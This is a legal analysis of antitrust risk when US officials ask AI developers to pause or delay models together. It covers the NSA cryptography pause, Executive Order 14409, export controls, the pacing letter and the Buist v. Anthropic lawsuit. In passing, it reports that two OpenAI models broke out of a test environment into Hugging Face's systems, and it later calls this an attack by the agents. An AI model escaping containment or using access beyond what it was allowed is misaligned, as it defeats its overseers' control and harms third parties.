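# Antitrust Exposure When Governments Ask AI Developers to Hold Back Together

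## What governments have asked of AI developers, and the competition law it touches

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, stops rival companies from agreeing to compete less. Its usual targets are cartels, whose members agree to charge the same price or to produce less so that the price rises. In 2026 it became a problem for AI developers, for reasons that have little to do with prices. US officials asked several of them to hold models back or to stop certain research, because the most capable models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Some of the companies also want a way to slow down together.

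A company that slows down alone runs little antitrust risk. The risk grows with coordinated restraint, when competing developers delay, limit or stop releases or research together. If they do so by agreement, they may have made the kind of deal the law exists to prevent, and good motives are a weaker defense than most people expect. Whether a government's request, approval or order gives them a stronger defense depends on how far the government went and under what authority.

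### The request to pause cryptography research

The clearest case came to light in early December 2026. It involves the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, and three frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level). The developers had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and the government asked them to pause that work.

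*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, gives the fullest account of who complied. Citing two anonymous sources, it reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of the sources said Anthropic's research was on hold from October. Google's research nearly stopped in November, and at the end of that month the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused too.

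In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an article for the news site Axios, VandeHei (2026) traced the private talks back to the summer. In the full text, which interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* copied to the forum LessWrong, VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. They had worked with officials since then, including in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.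 Both were also adding safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement, which Google did not sign, neither mentions nor denies a request from the NSA or a pause. If anything, it leans against pausing, since the companies cite with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It would be odd for companies observing a pause to endorse that view, unless the pause was someone else's idea.

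For competition law, the safeguards may matter more than the silence about a pause. Two direct competitors announced in one document that both would limit what their commercial models do for customers. Both will now be less willing to help a customer probe a widely used cipher. The limit may be sensible, and each company may have decided on it independently before drafting began. Still, a plaintiff's lawyer would look first to the joint announcement for evidence of an agreement.

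Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to acknowledging the government's role. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said it was for the government to decide who sees what, and when. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had issued a statement the day before, which the White House circulated alongside the companies'. In the statement, which did not mention antitrust, Clayton called cooperation among the companies and the federal government essential to commercial leadership and national security, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports.

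The NSA may go further. Reuters' sources described draft rules that the agency has already shared with AI companies. Under these rules, people in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would find it harder to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Historically, the Commerce Department, not the NSA, has guarded against the spread of American cryptography.

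The pause harms competition. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work to it, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. If he is right, the restraint shifts discoveries from American companies to foreign ones without preventing them, which would also weaken any argument that the public gained something in return.

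### Testing, release reviews and export controls

The cryptography request was the latest of several steps that gave US officials a say over frontier models. The mildest came in August 2024, when the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models for testing, before and after public release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI and the NSA were the two bodies that the developers told about their progress on encryption. Agreements like those of 2024 let officials learn what a model can do but do not oblige the developer to hold it back.

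President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a larger arrangement that was also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's goals as accelerating AI innovation and improving security. These goals are in tension in the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and section 3 then sets up a way for the government to examine models before release.

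Section 3 works like this. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to fix a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design, with developers, a voluntary framework under which a developer can do the following:

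- ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the general release, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order sets no minimum delay, and it bars reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, then, a developer may decline the entire arrangement.

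The order does not address antitrust. The Attorney General, whose department enforces the antitrust laws, appears only in a section on prosecuting people who use AI for hacking and related crimes. The closing provisions disclaim any right or benefit that a private party could enforce against the government, so a developer could hardly present the order as a promise of protection. Yet the order brings competitors together, both through the release framework and by calling for a clearinghouse in which agencies and the AI industry coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

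While agencies were still writing the framework, officials were already holding models back by other means. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported two cases from June and July. Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad or to foreign nationals. OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in limited-access tiers because officials had concluded that its capabilities resembled those that triggered the restrictions on Anthropic.

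The Commerce Department handles most export controls of this type. Where it requires a licence, the exporter names the product, the recipient and the intended use, and officials decide each application individually. For an AI model, this gives the department a case-by-case veto over who may use it. Ignoring a licence requirement is an offence, so these controls are very different from a voluntary framework. The practical result may still look much the same from outside, since fewer people get the model and they get it later.

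Leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the voluntary framework at a White House meeting with officials on 4 August. The administration decided not to publish it, so what outsiders know comes from reporters, chiefly Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source (the developer does not release the model's parameters), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, though Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Developers may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly want the model as close to launch-ready as possible and will limit how the developer's own employees use it during the review.

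That preference for finished models means the review starts when a model is ready to sell and can delay its release by up to 30 days. Every developer that joins accepts a delay on the same terms. If developers could submit early versions, the review would run alongside the remaining work and might not delay the release.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Only a handful of companies took part, and the rules they accepted are private. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan they fear that such frameworks will shape the market and entrench closed models that carry a government stamp. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework altogether. Their makers face fewer hurdles and can use the time to catch up, but customers may come to prefer models that Washington has reviewed. Both effects are guesses for now. The complaint about secrecy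 is stronger, because a company cannot tell whether rules it has not read put it at a disadvantage.

Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in August. VandeHei's December account partly supports that description. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly, and sometimes slows them more, than the public knows. He did not name the models or the power officials used. If his report is right, the practice has moved well past the text of the order, since section 3 expressly gives no support to mandatory clearance.

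On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not call for a slowdown and creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported, promised to name someone to oversee it. The part that matters most for antitrust is the companies' promise to meet regularly to set safety standards and work out best practices. A standard about auditors is harmless enough, but one that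 kept every member from releasing a model until some condition was met would be a common delay that the members had written together.

### The developers' letter on pacing

Officials initiated all of these steps. On 28 July 2026 a request came instead from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at publication, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

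The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. Their main worry was AI that speeds up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. The letter came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

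Experts told Nolan that the companies want the government involved because a developer that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want neutral rules that verify a slowdown and bind every company at the same time. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is also how members of a cartel reason. Each oil producer would gladly pump less if it could be sure that the others would too, but it has no way to check on them. The labs' motives are very different, and the effects on the public may be too, but a court that looked only at the structure of the plan would immediately recognise it as that of a cartel.

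Critics raised three objections to the letter that also matter to the legal argument. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories run their own companies and "could just stop". He is right as a point of antitrust law, since a company that stops by itself has made no agreement with anyone. But stopping alone may achieve nothing, as the signatories believe. Other critics saw the letter as an attempt by incumbents to shut out challengers. The Next Web called that a charge and not a proven motive, which seems fair, but the same concern makes outsiders suspicious of any safety agreement that the largest firms have drafted.

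The letter named no mechanism. Some executives have been more specific. Amodei has proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, and Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, wanted a body that reviews models before launch. Under either plan, a public authority would have the power to stop a release. Some developers also want Congress to pass an antitrust exemption that would let them agree among themselves.

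### Section 1 of the Sherman Act in outline

The central provision in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so the Supreme Court held in *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911) that only unreasonable restraints break the law. The European Union has a comparable ban in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the United Kingdom has one in its Competition Act 1998.

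Two questions decide most Section 1 cases. Did separate companies agree on something? And did the agreement restrain trade unreasonably?

An informal, unsigned understanding that each side relies on is enough to count as an agreement. But Section 1 does not reach a company that acts on its own judgment, even when it does exactly what its rivals are doing. So in the cryptography case, the fact that three developers paused within a couple of months of one another does not by itself show a violation.

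How strictly courts judge an agreement depends first on who made it. They are more suspicious of horizontal agreements, which are between competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic, than of deals between a developer and a company that rents it computing power. The most relevant kind of horizontal agreement here is the output restriction, in which competitors agree to make, develop or sell less than they would if they were competing. Limiting supply tends to raise prices, so an output restriction can have much the same effect as price-fixing.

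Courts apply the per se rule to a few types of horizontal agreement, which are unlawful whatever their reasons or effects. Price-fixing is the standard example, and the others include bid-rigging, dividing customers or territories among rivals, and plain output restrictions. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants may not argue that their prices were fair or their purpose worthy. Judges adopted the rule because they had learned from long experience that these agreements almost never help anyone except the parties, and that a full trial of each would be wasted effort.

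Everything else falls under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the test's three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition in a particular market. If it does, the defendants must show a benefit to competition that justifies the restraint. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the choice between the two rules often decides the case.

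A safer product that more people buy counts as a benefit to competition, but a lower chance of disaster for the world at large does not obviously count as one, however much it matters. This causes much of the difficulty for AI developers.

Four kinds of enforcers can act. The Justice Department can bring civil suits, and it is the only one of the four that can bring criminal charges under Section 1, which in practice it reserves for per se cartels. A convicted company faces fines of up to $100 million, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. The Federal Trade Commission can bring civil cases against the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue, including on behalf of their residents. Private parties can sue for three times their proven loss (treble damages) if an unlawful agreement has injured their business or property. Subscribers sued AI developers in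 September 2026.

A friendly administration controls only some of the parties who can bring an antitrust suit. Even if the NSA favors a pause, a state attorney general or a class of customers can still challenge it. A private plaintiff generally has four years to sue, so an agreement made in December 2026 could still end up in court after the next president, who may not support it, takes office in January 2029.

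### Four degrees of government involvement

Officials, executives and reporters use words such as "voluntary", "cooperation" and "approved" loosely, and the legal answer turns on the differences among them. A scale of four steps keeps them apart:

1. **Government knows.** Officials have learned of the restraint and have taken no position on it.
2. **Government encourages.** Officials ask for the restraint, urge it or praise it, but a company that refuses breaks no law.
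3. **Government approves or supervises.** Officials who can reject or change the particular restraint examine it and let it stand.
4. **Government orders.** A statute, regulation or binding direction requires the restraint, and a company that disobeys faces a penalty.

Whether officials have encouraged or approved an industry's restraint depends on what they reviewed. A minister who welcomes the industry's caution has encouraged it, while an official who reads the terms and strikes one out has supervised it. Whether officials have encouraged or ordered the restraint depends on whether a company may lawfully refuse, a distinction that pressure blurs. Anthropic had two models suspended under export controls in the summer, so it knew what the government could do to a developer when the NSA made a request in the autumn. Such a request still belongs at step 2, but near the top of it.

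The scale measures facts and does not determine the legal result, since an official may approve a restraint in detail without having the power to make it lawful. The events of 2026 fall on the scale as follows.

| Event | Who started it | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Government | 1, knows |
| Executive Order 14409, as written | Government | 2, encourages |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government | 4, orders; 3 for each customer that officials approve |
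| Staged rollout of GPT-5.6 | Government | 3 or 4; the legal basis is unclear |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Companies and their staff | No restraint yet |
| August release framework | Government, with the largest developers | 2 by its terms; 3 or higher if officials reject models |
| White House Accord | Government and companies together | 2, encourages |
| Cryptography pause | Government, on reports so far | 2; 4 if the NSA's draft rules become binding |

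Half of the entries are at step 2 or started there. This step is uncomfortable for developers because they have done what the government wanted but have no order to cite.

The middle column records who proposed the restraint, which may matter as much as the step. When government starts a restraint, an official picks the target and can approach each company alone. If the companies never discuss it with one another, there may be no horizontal agreement to challenge. When companies propose a restraint and ask government to approve it, they usually have a common plan before any official sees it. The question is then whether approval can cure that existing agreement. Officials who choose a restraint at least claim to act for the public, whereas rivals who choose one also stand to gain from it.

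In practice the two origins mix. A developer might tell the NSA that it will pause if its competitors do. If the agency passes that offer on to them, the government's request starts to look like an agreement among rivals. The cryptography case could be of either kind. The developers first took their findings to the government, which then asked for the pause. The private talks had been going on since the summer, and what each company said in them about the others is not public.

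## When following the same request becomes an agreement

Whether the cryptography pause involved an agreement under Section 1 depends on whether any of the three developers stopped in reliance on the others.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

The Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" in *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984) to decide whether there was an agreement. Each company has to commit to the plan, by words or conduct, on the understanding that the others are doing so too, but it does not have to like the plan. The Court said in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948) that going along with an unlawful scheme breaks the law as much as creating one. So a developer that joined a common pause only because it feared the NSA would still be part of the agreement.

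*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954) is the standard case on parallel conduct, where rivals do the same thing at about the same time. A new cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked the big film distributors for first-run films, and they all refused because they reserved new releases for eight downtown theatres. The owner sued for conspiracy and lost. Each distributor could justify its refusal for reasons that did not depend on its rivals, since a suburban cinema would earn less from a new film and compete with the downtown theatres. The Court accepted the uniform refusals as some evidence of an agreement but held that they did not themselves amount to one.

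*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) came out the other way, on facts closer to a government request. The manager of two dominant Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients. He demanded that they stop second-run cinemas from showing their best films for less than 25 cents or as half of a double bill. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the demand with each other, but the Court upheld the finding that they had conspired. Each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same demand, and that complying alone would lose it business while all would gain if all complied. The Court held that it was enough that they knew they were being invited to act together and took part.

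A useful test from these decisions is whether a company would have made the same choice if it had expected its rivals not to. The Baltimore distributors probably would have, but the Texas distributors had little reason to. A voluntary slowdown in AI looks more like the Texas case, because it puts the developer that slows down at a disadvantage and does much less good if the others carry on. But a request from a powerful agency gives each developer its own reason to comply. After its experience with export controls that summer, Anthropic might well have paused its cryptography research even if every rival had refused.

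*Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) requires a complaint alleging an antitrust conspiracy to contain facts that suggest an agreement. Telephone customers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that none had entered. The Court dismissed the suit because the alleged facts were just as consistent with each company acting independently. The customers had also quoted Qwest's chief executive, Richard Notebaert, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The justices looked at his other published remarks, in which he called that business uneconomic, and gave the quotation little weight. A judge could likewise read an AI executive's whole essay, including the passages that a plaintiff left out.

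Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for the extra facts that turn parallel conduct into evidence of agreement. The usual ones are a shared motive, a step that would hurt a company if it acted alone, and frequent contact between rivals. None is conclusive. In an industry with only a few large companies, they watch and often follow each other, which is legal.

### A common contact as the hub

Competitors can also agree without speaking to one another. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, they coordinate through a common contact, the hub, which deals with each of them (the spokes) separately. Courts call the understanding that links the competitors the "rim" of the wheel. Without a rim, there are only separate deals with the hub, and courts judge those under the more lenient rule of reason.

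The retailer Toys "R" Us lost such a case in a federal appeals court in 2000 (*Toys "R" Us v. FTC*). It had pressed toy makers to keep their popular products out of warehouse clubs, which sold toys for less. The makers did not want to give up those sales while their rivals kept them, so the retailer carried assurances from one to another, and those assurances formed the rim, the agreement among the makers. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), by contrast, several makers had adopted minimum advertised prices under pressure from a large guitar retailer. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of the complaint. It reasoned that each maker had its own reason to please its biggest customer, and that attending the same trade meetings did not suggest a conspiracy.

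A government agency can be a hub in this sense, because a hub need not be a competitor, make money from the scheme, or be liable itself. The Supreme Court held in *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was outside the antitrust laws, and the same reasoning would apply to the NSA. The only defendants would then be the spokes, here the developers. Whether the agency's part in the restraint protects them is a separate issue that arises only if they have agreed.

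Still, an agreement among the companies is harder to infer when the party pressing them is a government agency. Guitar makers who gave in to a retailer feared losing sales. Developers who give in to the NSA may fear losing export licences, government contracts or good relations with the White House, and a judge would easily believe that each acted in its own interest. A plaintiff would need evidence of what officials told each company about the others.

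### Four ways to make the same request

If an official approaches each developer separately and in secret, without mentioning the others, and all of them pause, they probably have not agreed with one another. The Court in *Twombly*, quoting a leading treatise, described conduct like this as "independent responses to common stimuli", and an official request is a clear example of such a stimulus. The press accounts of the cryptography pause fit this scenario fairly well because separate conversations would tend to produce staggered dates, though staggered dates would not rule out an understanding among the developers. A developer that later learns from the news that its rivals have paused, and continues its own pause, has still made its own choice.

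Antitrust exposure increases if the official adds that the other developers have already agreed, which is the spoken equivalent of the Texas letter. A developer that pauses because it now expects not to fall behind has accepted an invitation to act jointly. The message alone does not prove this, since the developer may have intended to pause anyway, so its reply would matter a great deal. "We will pause" answers the government, but "We will pause for as long as they do" sets a condition for competitors. Once the official passes that condition on, the developers have an agreement with each other, which forms the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

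Officials may also bluff by telling every developer that the others have agreed to pause when none has. If each developer then paused because of this, a court could find an agreement even though no plan existed beforehand, since each company meant to act in common with its rivals. It could instead find that a third party's lie had misled them all. The case law does not settle the question.

A joint meeting that sets dates carries the most antitrust risk. If the companies tell one another there when they will stop, they have a horizontal agreement, and the official is a witness to it. If the official reads out dates and the companies go away to consider them, their position is more defensible, since attendance is weak evidence under *Musical Instruments*. But a company that heard its rivals accept a date and then kept to that date would struggle to persuade a jury that it had decided alone.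 A company is safer if it says at the meeting that it will answer separately, and then does so in writing. European law is harsher, because EU courts presume that a company that attended a meeting joined any anticompetitive plan discussed there unless it openly distanced itself.

Finally, a developer might announce in public that it will slow down if its rivals do. Section 1 does not cover such an offer if nobody accepts it, but the Federal Trade Commission can act earlier under its own statute. In 2006 it took action against Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, because the company's chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to describe the terms on which it would stop a price war. The rival publisher had not accepted the offer, but the FTC still acted, and Valassis settled.

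Even when a rival does respond, the result is uncertain. In October 2008 an AirTran executive told analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta announced a fee within weeks, and AirTran followed. Passengers sued in 2009. The judge let the case proceed to evidence-gathering, and the airlines won without a trial in 2017. Delta had its own reasons for the fee, including its merger with Northwest, which already charged one. The AirTran remark was more explicit than most of what AI executives have written, and it still did not prove an agreement, though it was enough to keep the airlines in court for eight years.

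### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers brought the first case to test these rules on AI developers, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* (No. 3:26-cv-10693), filed on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which some reports still call xAI), and the only claim is under Section 1. Any agreement described below is the plaintiffs' allegation, and no court has found that any of the companies agreed to anything. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the fullest account. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers to those services nationwide.

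They treat an essay as the offer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which their models become more capable. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he wrote, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a more capable swarm might do. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
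2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei added that some forms of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plaintiffs understandably quote those words, which closely follow the reasoning of a cartel. The rest of the sentence refers to the United States' lead in AI, which makes it sound a little less like an appeal to competitors.

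The plaintiffs say the acceptance came the same day. Within about an hour Musk quoted the proposal and wrote "Dario is right". Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". The Next Web's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reported that he also promised OpenAI would match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to the standards body he had proposed in July.

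On 14 September Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei had asked Washington to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman wrote in response that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also say that representatives of the companies had been meeting in a working group since July.

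The plaintiffs' case centres on the exchange about the waiver. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that they present Amodei's request as proof that the companies recognised their plan as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has compelled the conduct. Officials had not encouraged it either, and President Trump had publicly rejected the calls for regulation. The alleged agreement therefore sits at the bottom of the scale of government involvement.

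The plaintiffs claim an unusual loss. They say that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements as well as for today's model, so the same monthly fee buys less if developers agree to slow the improvements. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" and do not allege that subscription prices rose. Whether Section 1 addresses this kind of harm is a separate question. A more immediate difficulty, which the plaintiffs concede, is that subscribers had not yet seen any effect, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop. The plaintiffs seek treble damages, an injunction against the agreement and a jury trial.

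When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the companies had received the complaint but had not yet responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Acceptance or applause

The plaintiffs have a better case on agreement than the novelty of the lawsuit suggests. Amodei addressed a specific group of competitors, told them what they should do together and explained why none of them would lose ground to the others. The heads of the other companies answered in public within hours. If those answers were acceptances, the plaintiffs hardly need plus factors, though they have a good one. In the July letter on pacing, the signatories had described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, so they had said in writing that they would not expect any company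 to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. Making the exchange public does not help the defendants, because Section 1 covers public agreements as well as secret ones.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept any company's right to slow down by itself, and to lobby for regulation or an exemption. They oppose the "shortcut" of companies deciding among themselves to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety, so he seems to share the companies' fears.

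The companies' best answer is a closer reading of the exchange. On 12 September Altman promised only to admit outside evaluators, which a company can do while developing at full speed. Amodei said the part of his plan that would limit the pace would need government support. On that reading, he was asking for permission to negotiate, which implies that the negotiation had not happened. Musk's three words express an opinion about an essay, and the work Lehane described could have been about testing methods or incident reports. Nobody has identified a date, a capability limit or a delayed model to which the four companies committed themselves, and without such terms it is hard to show that they committed to a common scheme. Public advocacy also has its own legal protection.

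The companies can also argue that each reached its view separately. After the Hugging Face attack, weeks before the first essay, Altman told a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace its development, and the attack had already led OpenAI to pause its training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, described Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. That essay is weaker evidence because Amodei wrote it after the lawsuit. It also restates the plan in a form that is much easier to defend. In September companies were to coordinate on limits, while in November democratic governments and industry were to "work together to govern the pace of AI".

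The allegations, which a judge must accept as true at this stage, are probably enough to satisfy *Twombly* for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The plaintiffs name the speakers and the dates, and they allege private meetings that a judge cannot dismiss as coincidence. The case against SpaceXAI is weaker. Levine's account of the complaint lists no SpaceXAI executive among the July signatories, and Lehane did not name the company, so the plaintiffs have little besides Musk's post.

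The plaintiffs would need more evidence to win at trial. Stan notes that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, so their case rests on public statements until the companies hand over their records. The minutes of the working group, if anyone kept them, would matter more than anything the executives posted. If the members compared release schedules or discussed how far to hold back training, the companies would have great difficulty claiming that they acted independently. If the members compared only test results, the public statements would look more like praise for an essay than evidence of an agreement.

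The same records could also be relevant to the cryptography pause. The three companies that Lehane described as working together reportedly all stopped their research at the NSA's request, and their private talks with officials began the same summer as the working group. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to know whether the pause came up in the working group.

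## Whether delaying a release is an unlawful restraint

If the working group's records did show an agreement, a judge would next ask what the companies had agreed to hold back and how strictly to review that agreement. Under the per se rule, the companies' reasons would not matter. Even under the rule of reason, courts have rarely accepted safety, the justification AI developers would give.

### Dates, pauses and test thresholds

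In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, counts limits on developing a product as output restrictions. On this view, companies can restrict output without taking anything off sale.

A shared release date easily fits the description. If three developers agree that none will release a new model before March, customers who would have had one in January must wait. Releasing the models eventually does not help the developers much. In *Detroit Auto Dealers Association v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court agreed with the Federal Trade Commission that car dealers had restrained trade unreasonably by agreeing to close on Saturdays and most weekday evenings, although no dealer had promised to sell fewer cars.

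A development pause is a little harder to classify because customers lose something that does not exist yet. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege a similar loss. But US enforcers have treated competition in research as worth protecting since at least the 1960s, and a pause limits that competition.

How far a shared testing threshold restrains developers depends on what they have agreed to do when a model fails. If they agree only to run the same tests and publish the scores, they have agreed on a way of measuring, and each may still release a model that does badly. If they promise not to release a failing model, they have agreed to keep a class of products off the market. If one company's failed test obliges the others to stop work too, they have agreed to a conditional pause in development.

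### The argument for the per se rule

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the case against a coordinated pause rests mainly on its form. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Frontier developers compete with one another.
2. In a coordinated pause they agree to develop or sell less, for a time, than each would choose to alone.
3. Agreements of this kind harm customers so reliably that courts condemn them without hearing the reasons.
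4. The pause does not serve some larger joint project that needs it.

If all four hold, the pause is unlawful per se and the court does not consider AI risk. Companies that sell rival subscriptions will find the first hard to dispute. The developers also can't easily deny the second, since a pause that changed nobody's plans would be pointless.

The third comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court said it ordinarily condemns price-fixing and output limits among competitors "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But the case is awkward for a plaintiff to cite, because the Court did not apply the per se rule. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, had capped the number of football games that colleges could sell to television. Colleges cannot play football unless they agree on the size of the field and the number of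 players, so the Court thought it should consider the justifications for their other agreements too.

The NCAA still lost, because its plan had raised prices and cut the number of broadcasts, and it could not show that college football needed the plan. So a developer that defeats the fourth premise can present a defense but may still lose.

### The argument for the rule of reason

Developers could try to rebut the fourth premise with the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which covers limits on competition that help a legitimate joint activity work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two Illinois retailers built a shared building and promised not to sell certain of each other's goods there. Neither would have invested if the other could use the site to take its customers. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity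 through integration of efforts". The Justice Department and the FTC took the same position in joint guidelines they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024.

For AI developers, the joint activity would be safety research. Suppose several of them investigate a dangerous capability together and promise not to train new models on what they learn until the study ends. Members share more because the promise stops their partners from using the findings to race ahead of them, which makes it a credible ancillary restraint. A general slowdown would not qualify, because the slowdown itself is what the companies want and any joint research is a by-product.

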